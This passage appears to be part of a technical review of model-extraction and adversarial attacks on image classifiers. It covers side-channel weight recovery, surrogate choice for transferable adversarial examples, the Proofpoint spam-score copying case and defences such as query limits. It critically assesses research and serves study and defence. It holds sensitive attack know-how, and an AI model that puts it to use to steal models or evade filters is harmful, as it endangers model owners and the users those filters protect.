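The simulation runs the target network and records the number of ones in each partial sum's binary form, or the number of bits that change when a new sum overwrites the old one. The attacker receives these counts exactly, as if a probe could measure each operation in isolation. The attacker also knows the architecture and the inputs. The simulation does not cover recovering the batch normalisation parameters, so in effect the attacker knows those too.

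From there the attack recovers 16-bit weights one at a time by correlation analysis, as BarraCUDA did. The attacker uses the recovered weights to calculate later partial sums and the inputs to later layers, so any mistakes carry forward.

The main target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with six convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and an accuracy of 84.45%. Even with 150,000 traces, the attacker got some weights wrong. The same kind of idealised attack on AES recovers the whole key with fewer than ten traces.

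BarraCUDA's target had random weights and received random inputs, so Qaiss and colleagues checked whether these conditions made for a fair test. They attacked two untrained versions of their classifier with 10,000 traces each. The first had weights spread evenly between −5 and 5, and its values grew from layer to layer until they exceeded the 16-bit format's maximum. The second had the default starting weights of PyTorch, a common software library, and its values shrank towards zero. In both cases the attacker got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onwards. The attack got much further into the trained network, and it made fewer errors in nearly every layer when the inputs were ordinary pictures instead of random pixels.

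### Weights that rounding makes identical

Without noise, the attacker can pick a wrong weight only if it predicts the same signal as the correct one in every trace. Rounding makes this surprisingly common. A 16-bit floating-point number holds roughly three significant decimal digits. Suppose a chip keeps exactly three, the input is 1, and the attacker must decide whether the weight is 0.123 or 0.124.

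| Total so far | New total if the weight is 0.123 | New total if the weight is 0.124 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.123 | 0.124 |
| 5.12 | 5.243, stored as 5.24 | 5.244, stored as 5.24 |
| 512 | 512.123, stored as 512 | 512.124, stored as 512 |

If the total so far is 0, the two weights give different results. If it is 5.12, rounding removes the digit that distinguished them. If it is 512, any weight between −0.5 and 0.5 would leave the total unchanged. Another input may still separate the two weights. For example, with a total of 5.12 and an input of 4, the results are 5.61 and 5.62.

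The gap between neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers grows with their size, from about 0.00006 near 0.1 to about 0.008 between 8 and 16. Partial sums tend to grow as the chip adds more products, so later weights in a kernel are harder to determine. Multiplication also rounds its results. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, the correct weight and one of its nearest neighbours gave the same product for about 25% of inputs on average. After the addition, the second weight in a kernel and its neighbour gave the same partial sum for about half of all inputs, and this share approached 100% for weights late in a long sum.

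More traces help because each new input is another chance to tell two candidates apart. If a fraction $c$ of inputs cannot separate them, and the inputs are independent, the probability that $n$ traces all fail is

$$c^{\,n}$$

If only one input in 100,000 separates two candidates, a set of 5,000 traces has about a 95% chance of containing no such input, and a set of 150,000 still has about a 22% chance. With 550,000 weights to recover, even a small share of such cases would leave many errors.

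The attacker also sees only a count of bits, so two different totals can produce the same signal. This happened less often when the signal was the number of changed bits than when it was the number of ones.

An attacker who targets a cipher does not have these problems, because ciphers use exact arithmetic and are designed so that a small change in the key has a large, irregular effect on the result. In a neural network, a small change in a weight usually has a small effect, which rounding can erase.

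### Too little variety in deep layers

Correlation analysis also needs inputs that vary. The attacker can vary the pixels entering the first layer, but the values inside the network tend to become more alike from layer to layer, because a classifier has to ignore most differences between images. Photographs of many different horses should all be classified as "horse". ReLU reduces the variation further by turning negative values into zeros. If a weight's input is zero in every trace, the weight never affects the sum and the traces contain no information about it.

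Factors other than depth also matter. As Qaiss and colleagues added traces, errors in the CIFAR-10 classifier fell quickly in the third and fifth convolutional layers and slowly in the second and fourth. The last layer soon had no errors. The layer before it, whose inputs took only a few distinct values, improved slowly.

Convolutional layers partly solve this problem, because a kernel uses the same weights at many positions in the image. A weight's input may nearly always be zero at one position but take many values at another. Earlier attacks used one fixed position, but Qaiss and colleagues chose, for each weight, the position where its input took the most distinct values. They tried both with 40,000 traces on VGG-11, a larger image classifier. The attack failed with a fixed position, but with the chosen positions it produced a copy as accurate as the original.

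### How many traces a working copy needs

Qaiss and colleagues measured a copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10's test images to check whether it worked. The table shows how many noise-free traces the copy needed to match the original when bit changes were the signal.

| Network | Layers to recover | Weights | Original accuracy (%) | Traces for a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 84.45 | 5,000 |
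| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 92.78 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 92.59 | 200,000 were not enough |

With the number of ones as the signal, the small classifier needed 20,000 traces instead of 5,000.

Copies of the small classifier made from 6,000 or 7,000 traces were noticeably less accurate than the one made from 5,000, because the attack had reversed the signs of all the weights for one of the ten classes. Signs are hard to recover in the last layer because its inputs are never negative, as Joud and colleagues had found on a microcontroller. An attacker with a few labelled images can notice that the copy consistently gets that class wrong and correct the error. The same problem affects most layers in VGG-11 and ResNet-18. The attacker can detect a reversed kernel in these networks because it feeds wrong values into the next layer, whose weights then correlate poorly with the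 traces.

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have a similar number of weights, and their longest sums are equally long, so depth plausibly explains why one attack succeeded and the other failed. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. In VGG-11, they needed 500 traces to approximately recover the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth.

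That rate of growth cannot continue through the whole network, however. If the number kept doubling after the fifth layer, the eleventh would need 320,000 traces, but 20,000 were enough for a working copy. Either the growth slows or the copy tolerates more errors in its later layers. Three networks are also too few to establish an exponential law, particularly when nobody knows how many traces ResNet-18 would need. The attack on that network got as far as the second-to-last layer before failing. The run took about 2,400 hours of graphics-processor time, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent, and a larger run would have cost more.

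An attacker who recovers only some of a network's layers can still use them. Where recovery fails, the best guess for each weight no longer stands out from the other guesses, so the attacker can tell which layers to trust. Qaiss and colleagues kept the trusted layers and retrained the rest. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer labelled images they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original network's accuracy.

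### Why a copy with wrong weights still works

Many of the errors disappear inside the network. If a wrong weight changes a neuron's sum from −0.30 to −0.31, ReLU turns both into zero, and the next layer receives the correct value. Rounding can similarly remove a small error when it is added to a large total, so the rounding that hides a weight's exact value from the attacker also makes that value less important.

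Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight in the fourth convolutional layer to the next 16-bit value and compared the partial sums that followed with the originals. Within a few additions, more than 80% of the sums were identical. Across the whole network, ReLU and batch normalisation reduced the share of wrong values, while convolutions and max pooling increased it, because each of their outputs depends on several inputs.

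Horváth and colleagues had been more pessimistic in their 2024 review, concluding that even the slightest errors can leave a copy useless. They added random noise to the weights of trained networks to imitate an imperfect attack. MobileNet stayed above 77.8% accuracy only if the correlation between the altered and original weights was higher than 0.9994.

The two findings are easier to reconcile once the errors are put on the same scale. If $r$ is the size of the noise relative to the spread of the weights, the correlation is

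$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.9994 corresponds to noise of about 3.5% on every weight. Moving a 16-bit weight to a neighbouring value normally changes it by at most 0.1%, and in a simulation without noise many weights are recovered exactly. Rounding errors are therefore much smaller than those the review tested. But Qaiss and colleagues do not report the overall size of their errors, and they did not test MobileNet, so some networks may be more sensitive to errors than the ones they chose.

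### Adding realistic noise

A 16-bit number has at most 16 ones, so the ideal signal always lies between 0 and 16. Qaiss and colleagues added random noise to this signal and attacked the small classifier again. When the noise had a standard deviation of 4, they needed about 200,000 traces to make a working copy, 40 times as many as without noise. At a standard deviation of 8 they needed about 400,000, and at 16 even 800,000 were not enough.

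Real measurements are far noisier. Qaiss and colleagues could not read the noise level directly from BarraCUDA's data, so they simulated its experiment and adjusted the noise until they recovered about as many weights as BarraCUDA had. The resulting noise had a standard deviation of 850, more than 50 times the largest possible signal.

They then simulated an attack with the same noise on a trained EfficientNet-B0, using natural images and letting errors carry forward. With 12.24 million traces, the attack recovered the exact values of 33.9% of the 864 weights in the first layer and 1.74% of those in the second. The figure for the small classifier's first layer was 38.3%.

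The same noise and number of traces had given 85.76% in the first layer when the weights and inputs were random and the attacker knew all the earlier weights. All three conditions changed at once, so the results do not show which mattered most. The weights may be part of the reason, because trained weights are mostly close to zero, where 16-bit values are packed closely together, while weights drawn evenly from −5 to 5 are mostly larger, where the values are further apart. If so, BarraCUDA's random network was an easier target in its first layers than a trained one would have been, although random networks are harder to attack in deep layers.

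These percentages count only exact matches, which is a strict standard because a copy can work without them. Qaiss and colleagues do not report how accurate a copy would be at this noise level, but with so little of the second layer recovered, the attacker could hardly calculate the inputs to the third layer.

### What a simulation can establish

A failure with perfect measurements is strong evidence against this method, because a real probe would provide less information. It is weaker evidence against other methods. This attack used one position per weight in each trace and kept only its best guess before moving on. Horvath and colleagues had already reduced the number of traces needed on real hardware by combining several moments at which a chip uses the same weight, which the simulation does not include. An attack could also go back and correct earlier guesses, but Qaiss and colleagues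 doubt that this would help much, because a small error usually disappears from later sums before it can be detected. They believe that recovering full models in practice will require new techniques, not just better probes and more traces.

The rounding results also depend on how the chip adds. The simulation keeps every partial sum in 16 bits, as some software for graphics processors does. Horvath and colleagues measured a language model with 16-bit weights on a desktop graphics card, but that chip added the products in 32-bit format. This format preserves many more digits, so neighbouring weights would produce the same sum less often. Fillo and colleagues recovered a 32-bit weight exactly with a few hundred traces, but it was the first weight in its sum, so its product lost no digits by being added to an earlier total.

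Integer arithmetic is the largest untested case. Chips normally add the products of 8-bit numbers in a 32-bit integer, which is large enough to hold the exact total. If the running total is 1,000,000 and the next input is 1, a weight of 3 gives 1,000,003 and a weight of 4 gives 1,000,004. Each weight also has only 256 possible values. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* describes correlation attacks as especially effective against such networks because there are fewer values to try, and the review by Horváth and colleagues lists several attacks that recovered 8-bit weights from FPGAs.

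Using integers would remove rounding within a sum but not the lack of variety in deep layers. Storing each layer's outputs in 8 bits could make that worse, since each input could then take at most 256 values. On the Jetson Orin Nano, the attacker also has to guess four weights at once in deeper layers. Qaiss and colleagues left integers to future work because mainstream models tend to use 16-bit floating point. That is reasonable for large models, but 8-bit weights are common on the small devices an attacker is most likely to obtain.

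### Watching neurons switch on and off

In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2026) take much less information from the side channel, using it only to detect whether a neuron is on or off. They then calculate the weights with methods similar to those that work from a network's outputs.

The target is a ReLU network on a microcontroller that returns only hard labels. The attacker knows the architecture but has no training data and no second device to practise on. The program computes ReLU in constant time, so the attacker learns nothing from timing. But the constant-time method turns the sign of the neuron's value into a string of 32 ones or 32 zeros, which is about the largest difference a chip's data can have. A standard clustering algorithm sorts the electromagnetic traces into two groups by similarity. The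 attacker does not need to know at first which group means the neuron is "on".

To find a critical point, the attacker does a binary search of about 40 comparisons between two inputs that put a neuron in different states. Output-based attacks look for the same points but cannot tell directly which neuron has switched. At a critical point the neuron's weighted sum and bias add up to zero, so each point gives one linear equation, and enough equations determine the neuron's weights up to a common factor. The traces also show which neurons in a layer are in the same state. This leaves two possible sets of signs for the whole layer, and only the correct one makes the next layer's equations consistent.

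The method can also handle pooling layers, because the electromagnetic signal comes from the neuron itself, before pooling. Max pooling can discard a neuron's value, so the neuron can switch without affecting the label, which defeats attacks that follow the decision boundary.

Coqueret and colleagues report these results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where agreement is the share of 10,000 test images to which the copy and the target gave the same label:

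| Network | Parameters | Queries | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, four hidden layers | 935,370 | 77 million | 97.2 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,721,802 | 67 million | 93.2 |
| Shortened MobileNet V1 | 5,234 | 400,000 | 88.4 |

The 2024 hard-label attack by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues recovered only the hidden layers of a network with the same design as the first one here. For comparison, Coqueret and colleagues also trained a copy of the shortened MobileNet on the labels from their own queries, and it agreed with the target on 21.1% of test images.

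Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the last layer. It has no ReLU, so the attacker has no switching to observe and has to train the layer on the target's labels. When the researchers joined the MobileNet's recovered layers to the target's real last layer, agreement rose to 99.56%.

These full extractions are also partly simulated, because they assume that the attacker can always read a neuron's state correctly from one trace. In the physical experiment on 12 neurons, the state read from one trace was right 85.9% of the time. At that rate, all 40 comparisons would be right for only about 0.2% of critical points. The attacker can repeat each measurement and take the majority result, and 13 traces should raise the success rate to 99.9% if the errors are independent. All 40 comparisons would then be right for 96.1% of critical points, but a first-layer neuron with 3,072 inputs needs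 3,073 points, and about 120 of them would still be wrong. Coqueret and colleagues suggest filtering out the bad points by solving the equations on different subsets, but have not tested this. Thirteen traces per query would also require about 870 million measurements for the largest network, compared with about 5 million for the shortened MobileNet.

Some of the obstacles that Qaiss and colleagues found appear here in a different form. Neurons with an input that is almost always zero can take up to ten times as many queries to recover. Small errors also build up with depth. In the shortened MobileNet, the largest weight error grew from about 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last hidden layer.

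Coqueret and colleagues did not test networks with integer weights, and they consider doing so the most important next step. They expect neuron states to be harder to read on graphics processors and other parallel chips, where many neurons switch at once.

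## Using recovered information to make adversarial examples

An attacker can fool a classifier without recovering anything about its design. Papernot and colleagues fooled MetaMind's digit classifier using a surrogate model whose architecture they chose themselves. Recovered information is therefore useful only to the extent that it improves on a blind attack of this kind. Estimates of that improvement vary widely, largely because researchers have compared against blind attacks of very different quality.

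### Knowing the target's family

Oh and colleagues measured the gain on 19 ready-made ImageNet classifiers from five families: SqueezeNet, VGG, VGG with batch normalisation (VGG-BN), ResNet and DenseNet. Networks in a family share the same basic design but differ in size, such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-152.

In each trial they set aside one network from each of the five families, trained kennen-o on the other 14, and had it predict the families of those five. Kennen-o was right 90.4% of the time with 100 queries and 94.8% with 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing. It could not have relied on depth alone, because the ResNets have between 21 and 156 layers and every plain VGG network has a VGG-BN counterpart with the same number of layers.

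They then made adversarial examples with nearly invisible changes and measured how often the targets misclassified them.

| What the attacker knows | Networks used to make the examples | Misclassified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the target nor its family | One from each family | 82.2 |
| The predicted family | Several from that family | 85.7 |
| The true family | Several from that family | 86.2 |
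| Everything | The target itself | 100 |

Predicting the family added 3.5 points, which is about a fifth of the gap between the blind attack and full knowledge:

$$\frac{85.7 - 82.2}{100 - 82.2} \approx 0.20$$

The metamodel's mistakes account for only half a point of the gap, so a better metamodel would hardly help. Most of the gap exists because knowing the family does not give the attacker the exact architecture or the weights.

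The gain is small partly because the blind attack already worked well. Its mixed set contained one network from every family, so it always included one from the target's family. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of concentrating on the right family rather than merely including it.

The percentages also include images that the targets misclassified without any attack, about 31% of all images on average. If the changes never turned a wrong answer into a right one, the blind attack succeeded on about 74% of the images that the targets had originally classified correctly, and the attack with the predicted family succeeded on about 79%.

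### Which targets were easier to fool

The results behind the average differ greatly between families. In the next table, each column is a family of targets, and each row shows which networks Oh and colleagues used to make the adversarial examples. When they attacked a family with its own members, they never used the target itself. The figures are the percentage of images misclassified.

| Examples made with | SqueezeNet | VGG | VGG-BN | ResNet | DenseNet |
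|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unaltered images) | 38 | 32 | 28 | 30 | 29 |
| SqueezeNet | 64 | 49 | 45 | 39 | 35 |
| VGG | 62 | 96 | 96 | 57 | 52 |
| VGG-BN | 50 | 85 | 95 | 47 | 44 |
| ResNet | 64 | 72 | 78 | 87 | 77 |
| DenseNet | 58 | 63 | 70 | 76 | 90 |
| One from each family | 70 | 93 | 93 | 75 | 80 |

Oh and colleagues compare the figures along each row and conclude that examples transfer best within a family. But an attacker chooses surrogates for a particular target, so the useful comparison is down a column.

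Using the right family instead of the mixed set raised misclassification by 12 points for ResNet targets and 10 points for DenseNet targets, but by only 3 and 2 points for the two VGG families. The experiment used just 100 images, so the VGG differences could easily be chance. Adversarial examples made with plain VGG networks fooled VGG-BN targets as often as those made with other VGG-BN networks, so confusing the two families might not weaken an attack much.

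For SqueezeNet, knowing the family made the attack less effective. The mixed set caused 70% misclassification, while the other SqueezeNet caused only 64%, no more than the ResNets did. The collection had only two SqueezeNets, so the attack on one of them had a single surrogate, while the mixed set had five. Several surrogates usually work better than one, because an example that fools all of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one network.

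An attacker who can query the target may also do better to use the queries in the attack itself than to identify the target's family, which took kennen-o 100 queries. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, combined a surrogate with a short search on the target, using the surrogate's gradients to decide which changes to try. With a ResNet-152 as the surrogate, they fooled a VGG-16 on 99.9% of attempts, with a median of six queries. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, ResNet surrogates without any such search caused only 72% misclassification on VGG targets. The two studies used different attack methods, so the queries may not explain the whole difference. But using a surrogate from a different family clearly didn't hinder the attack much when the attacker could test a few changes on the target.

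The attacker has to identify the family only once, whereas the search needs new queries for every image. The search is also impossible if the attacker has only one chance, for instance with a forged document that a classifier will inspect once.

### Surrogates with a recovered architecture

A side-channel attack can reveal much more than a classifier's architecture family. Maia and colleagues recovered the architectures of six image classifiers from the magnetic field around a graphics processor's power cable. They then trained a surrogate with each recovered architecture on CIFAR-10, which the targets had also been trained on. They repeated this on four processors and tested each surrogate with 5,000 adversarial examples, changing each pixel by at most 0.031 of the range from black to white.

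They also trained an ordinary surrogate with each of the six true architectures and tried it against every target. The table shows the percentage of examples that fooled the target. The first column of results is the average over the four processors, and the last two cover the five surrogates whose architecture did not match the target's.

| Target | Recovered architecture | True architecture | Best mismatch | Average mismatch |
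|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98.3 | 97.7 | 97.2 | 67.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 92.6 | 92.5 | 90.7 | 61.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 88.3 | 93.0 | 82.3 | 56.9 |
| VGG-11 | 63.6 | 60.2 | 54.0 | 41.3 |
| VGG-16 | 69.5 | 74.3 | 86.6 | 66.2 |
| AlexNet | 61.1 | 62.7 | 40.0 | 32.6 |
| Average | 78.9 | 80.1 | 75.1 | 54.4 |

The recovered architectures worked almost as well as the true ones as surrogates, so errors in the recovery made little difference. They beat mismatched surrogates by about 24 points on average but the best of them by less than 4, so the benefit of recovering the architecture depends on which surrogate the attacker would otherwise have used.

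An attacker could not know beforehand which mismatched surrogate would be best for each target, but the average includes some very poor choices. Surrogates based on AlexNet, an old and relatively inaccurate design, fooled the other targets only 10% to 12% of the time. Networks of those targets' designs misclassify 7% to 11% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images anyway, so the AlexNet examples had almost no effect. An attacker who used ResNet-34 against all six targets would have succeeded 73.6% of the time on average, about 5 percentage points less than with the recovered architectures. ResNet-34 is chosen here in hindsight, but ResNets also did well as surrogates in the experiment by Oh and colleagues.

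A surrogate with a different architecture can work better than one with the same architecture as the target, and VGG-16 is the clearest case. Adversarial examples made with a ResNet-18 surrogate fooled it 86.6% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those made with another VGG-16. Surrogates using the architectures recovered on the four processors had success rates from 55.2% to 77.4%. Some networks seem to produce examples that transfer well to many targets, and this can matter more than the surrogate's similarity to the target.

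Recovery can make much more difference when the target is unusual. Maia and colleagues also attacked four little-known MNIST classifiers. Against one small convolutional network, the recovered surrogate succeeded 87.8% of the time, while no mismatched surrogate exceeded 23.9%. But against one of the fully connected networks, a surrogate with a different fully connected architecture succeeded 97.5% of the time, so recovery could add at most 2.5 percentage points.

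Maia and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their side channel "effectively turns a black-box into a white-box attack". The surrogates they call "white-box" have the target's architecture but not its weights. Even with the true architecture, more than a third of the attacks on AlexNet and VGG-11 failed.

### Choosing the wrong answer

The largest reported gain comes from targeted attacks, which succeed only if the classifier gives one particular wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. These are harder than the attacks in the experiments so far, where any wrong label counted as a success.

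In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) recovered the architecture of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet from the pattern of memory accesses on a graphics processor, using a method later named DeepSniffer. The recovered architecture was nearly exact, with one missing normalisation layer and one extra ReLU, though several sets of layer sizes fitted the evidence. They used a profiling program to imitate the signals a probe on the memory connections would pick up, so the experiment does not show what a real probe would have recovered.

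They made targeted examples with four surrogates at a time, using 100 images from each of ten classes.

| Surrogates | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, Inception, AlexNet and DenseNet | 14.6 |
| Four VGG networks | 18.1 |
| Four DenseNets | 25.5 |
| Four deeper ResNets | 43.0 |
| Networks with the recovered architecture | 75.9 |

Hu and colleagues report that the recovered architecture improved on the four DenseNets by 50.4 points. But neither the mixed set nor the sets of VGGs and DenseNets contained a ResNet, whereas Oh and colleagues' blind attack always included a relative of the target. Hu and colleagues' baselines are therefore much weaker, which makes the gain look larger.

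An attacker who had learned only that the target was a ResNet could have reached 43.0%. Knowing the rest of the architecture added 32.9 points, still by far the largest gain over surrogates from the right family in any of these experiments. In a test on a single pair of classes, Hu and colleagues picked sets of four surrogates at random. The average success rate was 17% and the best was 34%, and every set that did better than 20% included a ResNet.

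Targeted attacks probably benefit more because the surrogate must predict where the target will give a chosen wrong answer, while an untargeted example only has to cross any one of the boundaries around the correct class. Targeted attacks also have more room to improve, since blind ones succeed 15% to 25% of the time, compared with 82% for blind untargeted attacks. However, the experiment covers only one target, whose close relatives are easy to find. Hu and colleagues also did not try surrogates with the exact ResNet-18 architecture, so it is unclear whether the small errors in the recovered version made the attack less successful.

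### What the weights add

All these surrogates had to learn their weights from data. Qaiss and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains by also recovering the target's weights, even with errors. They used the small CIFAR-10 classifier from their noise-free simulation.

They made adversarial examples with an exact copy of the target, with copies recovered from different numbers of traces, and with an ordinary surrogate trained on CIFAR-10. Each pixel could change by at most 5/255 (about 0.02), less than a tenth of the change that Papernot and colleagues allowed. A tight limit makes the comparison more informative, because large changes can fool a target even when the surrogate matches it poorly.

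The exact copy was more effective than the ordinary surrogate, as expected. A recovered copy was about as effective as the exact one once it was built from enough traces to match the original's accuracy on ordinary images. An attacker therefore does not need the exact weights to fool the classifier either.

Qaiss and colleagues also tested the models in which they had kept the recovered layers and retrained the rest. Examples made with these models fooled the target more often than those made with an ordinary surrogate, but the advantage shrank as more layers were retrained. The models were all about as accurate as the target, so accuracy cannot explain why the advantage shrank. The recovered layers probably help because they respond to the same details of an image as the target's own layers do.

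This baseline is stronger than a surrogate from the wrong family, but it is a single surrogate rather than a mixed set. The result also depends on measurements that no probe can yet provide. With realistic noise, the attack recovered too few weights to help much in building a surrogate.

Evidence from robot control also suggests that inherited weights matter. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) studies OpenVLA, which controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Its developers built it from Prismatic-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The researchers designed patches to place in the robot's view, using Prismatic or one of two other models as the surrogate, and measured how often the robot still completed its tasks.

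| Patch | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 68.8 |
| Blank | 48.2 |
| Random pattern | 49.0 |
| Made with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has the same underlying language model | 43.8 |
| Made with Prismatic-7B, the direct ancestor | 33.2 |

The last two rows show the most effective of three versions of the attack. A blank patch alone reduced task success considerably, presumably because it covered part of the scene, so the fair baseline is about 49% rather than 68.8%. Relative to that baseline, the patch made with the ancestor caused about three times as many additional failures as the one made with LLaVA. Patches made with PaliGemma-3B, which shares neither the target's language model nor its image-processing part, did little better than a random pattern.

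If a developer builds on a public model, attackers who find out which one may therefore have a good surrogate without any leak. Techniques for identifying the model behind an application could help them do this. The experiment does not separate the effect of similar architecture from that of inherited weights, because Prismatic shares both with OpenVLA.

### Transformers and better surrogates

The experiments by Oh, Maia and Hu all used convolutional networks. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches. How well adversarial examples transfer between the two types depends on the direction. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), examples made with the transformer ViT-B/16 fooled the convolutional network Inception-v3 much more often than examples made with Inception-v3 fooled ViT-B/16. With transformer surrogates, three established attack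 methods fooled four convolutional targets between 73.5% and 85.8% of the time. Transformers were also much better surrogates than convolutional networks for targets of a third type, which use neither convolutions nor the transformers' attention mechanism.

Learning that a target is a transformer would be more useful to an attacker who had planned to use a convolutional surrogate than to one who had a transformer surrogate from the start.

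The attacker can also improve the surrogate without learning anything about the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that networks make better surrogates after adversarial training, which is normally used as a defence and teaches a network to resist adversarial examples by training on them. Adversarial examples made with these networks consistently reduced the target's accuracy more than those made with ordinary networks, both within one type of network and between convolutional networks and transformers. The type of network still affected how well the examples transferred.

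Better methods for making the examples have a similar effect. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes changing an image through an image generator's compressed representation rather than pixel by pixel. This favours smooth changes over large areas, which different architectures are more likely to respond to in the same way. With two ResNets and a VGG-16 as surrogates, the method transferred better than earlier ones, and the improvement was largest on transformers, the targets least like the surrogates.

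These results suggest that matching the target's architecture helps less than it did in 2017, at least for attacks that succeed with any wrong answer. The evidence is inconclusive because it mostly compares one surrogate with another. A more useful test would compare a surrogate that has the target's recovered architecture with a strong mixed set of surrogates that includes both convolutional networks and transformers.

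The choice of test also affects how well an attack appears to transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) criticises the common practice of using a single undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate. In its experiments on defended systems, changing the surrogate alone produced high success rates under the usual protocol, but success dropped substantially under other protocols. An attack can fail if it relies on pixels that strongly affect the surrogate but that the target's defences smooth out or ignore. *Shared Vulnerabilities* also avoids the problem with Oh and colleagues' figures by testing only images that every surrogate and target had classified correctly. The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) also warns that success against ordinary models does not always carry over to defended ones.

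### When a faithful copy is a poor surrogate

An attacker who chooses the surrogate that agrees most often with the target may not get the most effective adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues succeeded with an inaccurate surrogate, and attacks built on an accurate one can fail.

*Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) compares an ordinary network with a spiking one, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. The spiking network converts each image into pulses partly at random, so the same query can produce different outputs. The researchers trained ordinary networks to copy both. The copies matched their targets' labels on natural images equally well, but adversarial examples made with them generally transferred less often to the spiking network.

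The results for MNIST were less consistent. With copies made by the method of Papernot and colleagues, attacks meant to cause any wrong answer succeeded 52.7% of the time on the ordinary network and 24.5% on the spiking one. With some other extraction methods, they succeeded more often on the spiking network. The researchers note that its randomness may have inflated those figures, since a label that changed by chance would count as a successful attack. Even so, agreement on ordinary images is weak evidence that two networks share the decision boundaries that adversarial examples depend on.

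### Attacks on working products

Most of these experiments used targets that researchers had trained or downloaded themselves. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes several against commercial products. In 2020, researchers at Berkeley copied online translation services and found that inputs that misled their copy also caused errors on the Google Translate and Systran websites. In 2021, Kaspersky's researchers attacked one of their company's malware detectors. They knew which features of a file the detector examined, because the customer's computer extracts those features before sending them to the company. They tried surrogates with various architectures, and most of the files they modified escaped detection. They relied on knowing the detector's inputs rather than its number of layers.

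The best-documented example of a classifier that revealed too much in its output is an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint. The filter gave each message numerical scores and recorded them in the header, the part of an email that carries technical information. In September 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security presented Proof Pudding, an attack that used these scores.

NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, states that an attacker could collect the scores, build a "copy-cat" classifier and use it to write emails that score better. According to MITRE ATLAS's fuller account, the researchers sent many emails through the filter and trained a small neural network to predict one of the scores from the words in a message. They studied the copy to find which words raised or lowered the score, then wrote malicious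 emails that received favourable scores from the real filter.

Nothing in that account suggests they knew the filter's architecture or needed to. They used the outputs to copy its behaviour, much as Papernot and colleagues had done, but each query gave them far more information. A filter that only accepted or rejected messages would have given them one of two labels per query. The score they copied generally ran from 1 to 999, so it could show that one wording was slightly safer than another even if the filter would have treated both messages the same way.

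Sources disagree about how much this helped an attacker. MITRE ATLAS says the researchers bypassed the live system, though it classes the case as an exercise rather than an incident involving real criminals. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint acknowledged that all versions of the product were affected but rated the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. It said the copied score was only an intermediate result, which the product did not use directly to block spam, and that the engine behind it played no part in detecting viruses or malware. Most customers also used a newer engine that continually adjusted its scoring for each recipient, so a copy made from old scores would not match it.

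Proofpoint had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its objection is reasonable, because a better intermediate score does not prove that a message would have reached someone's inbox. Neither the NIST entry nor MITRE's account gives a success rate or the number of emails that would have got through without the copy's help, so we can't measure how much the copy added.

The scores were easy to withhold. Proofpoint advised customers to reject messages to non-existent addresses, since the automatic replies could reveal the scores to the sender. It said customers could also remove the scores from message headers without affecting how well the filter worked.

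## What protecting a deployed model would require

Proofpoint's customers could remove the scores from their email headers without losing anything they needed. Most other defences make the model's outputs less useful, slow the model down or require a different chip. Each defence also works against only some attackers. Limiting the number of queries doesn't stop someone from taking measurements with a probe beside the chip, and shielding the chip against such probes leaves the model open to attacks that use queries.

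### Giving less away in the answers

The simplest defence against queries is to return only the winning label. Given only that label, kennen-o predicted a digit classifier's attributes barely better than chance. But honest users may need the probabilities that this defence withholds. For example, a clinic might want a doctor to check every scan that the classifier labels with less than 90% confidence.

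Several attacks also still work when a model returns only hard labels. Kennen-i predicted some of a model's attributes from one label each, and Maho and colleagues recognised known ImageNet models from labels. Papernot and colleagues needed only labels to train the surrogate they used to fool MetaMind's classifier. Researchers have calculated the weights of small networks from hard labels, though this takes a very large number of queries.

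A provider can limit queries too. The table shows how long some published attacks would take with a quota of 1,000 queries a day.

| Attack | What it recovered | Answers it used | Queries | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maho and colleagues | Which known model is in use | Top labels | Often fewer than 3 | Under a day |
| Kennen-i | 12 attributes, unreliably | Hard labels | 12 | Under a day |
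| Kennen-o | 12 attributes | Probabilities | 100 | Under a day |
| Tramèr and colleagues | A copy of a network with 2,225 parameters | Probabilities | 11,125 | 12 days |
| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | 100,480 parameters | Raw outputs | 3 million | 8 years |
| Chen and colleagues | 100,489 parameters, with four hidden neurons | Hard labels | 107 million | 290 years |
| Liu and colleagues | Most of about 6,800 parameters, in eight hidden layers | Raw outputs | 300 million | 820 years |

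This quota would stop the attacks that calculate exact weights but would hardly affect attribute prediction. It would also allow a direct search for adversarial examples. According to NIST, these searches take fewer than 1,000 queries, so an attacker could make at least one example a day.

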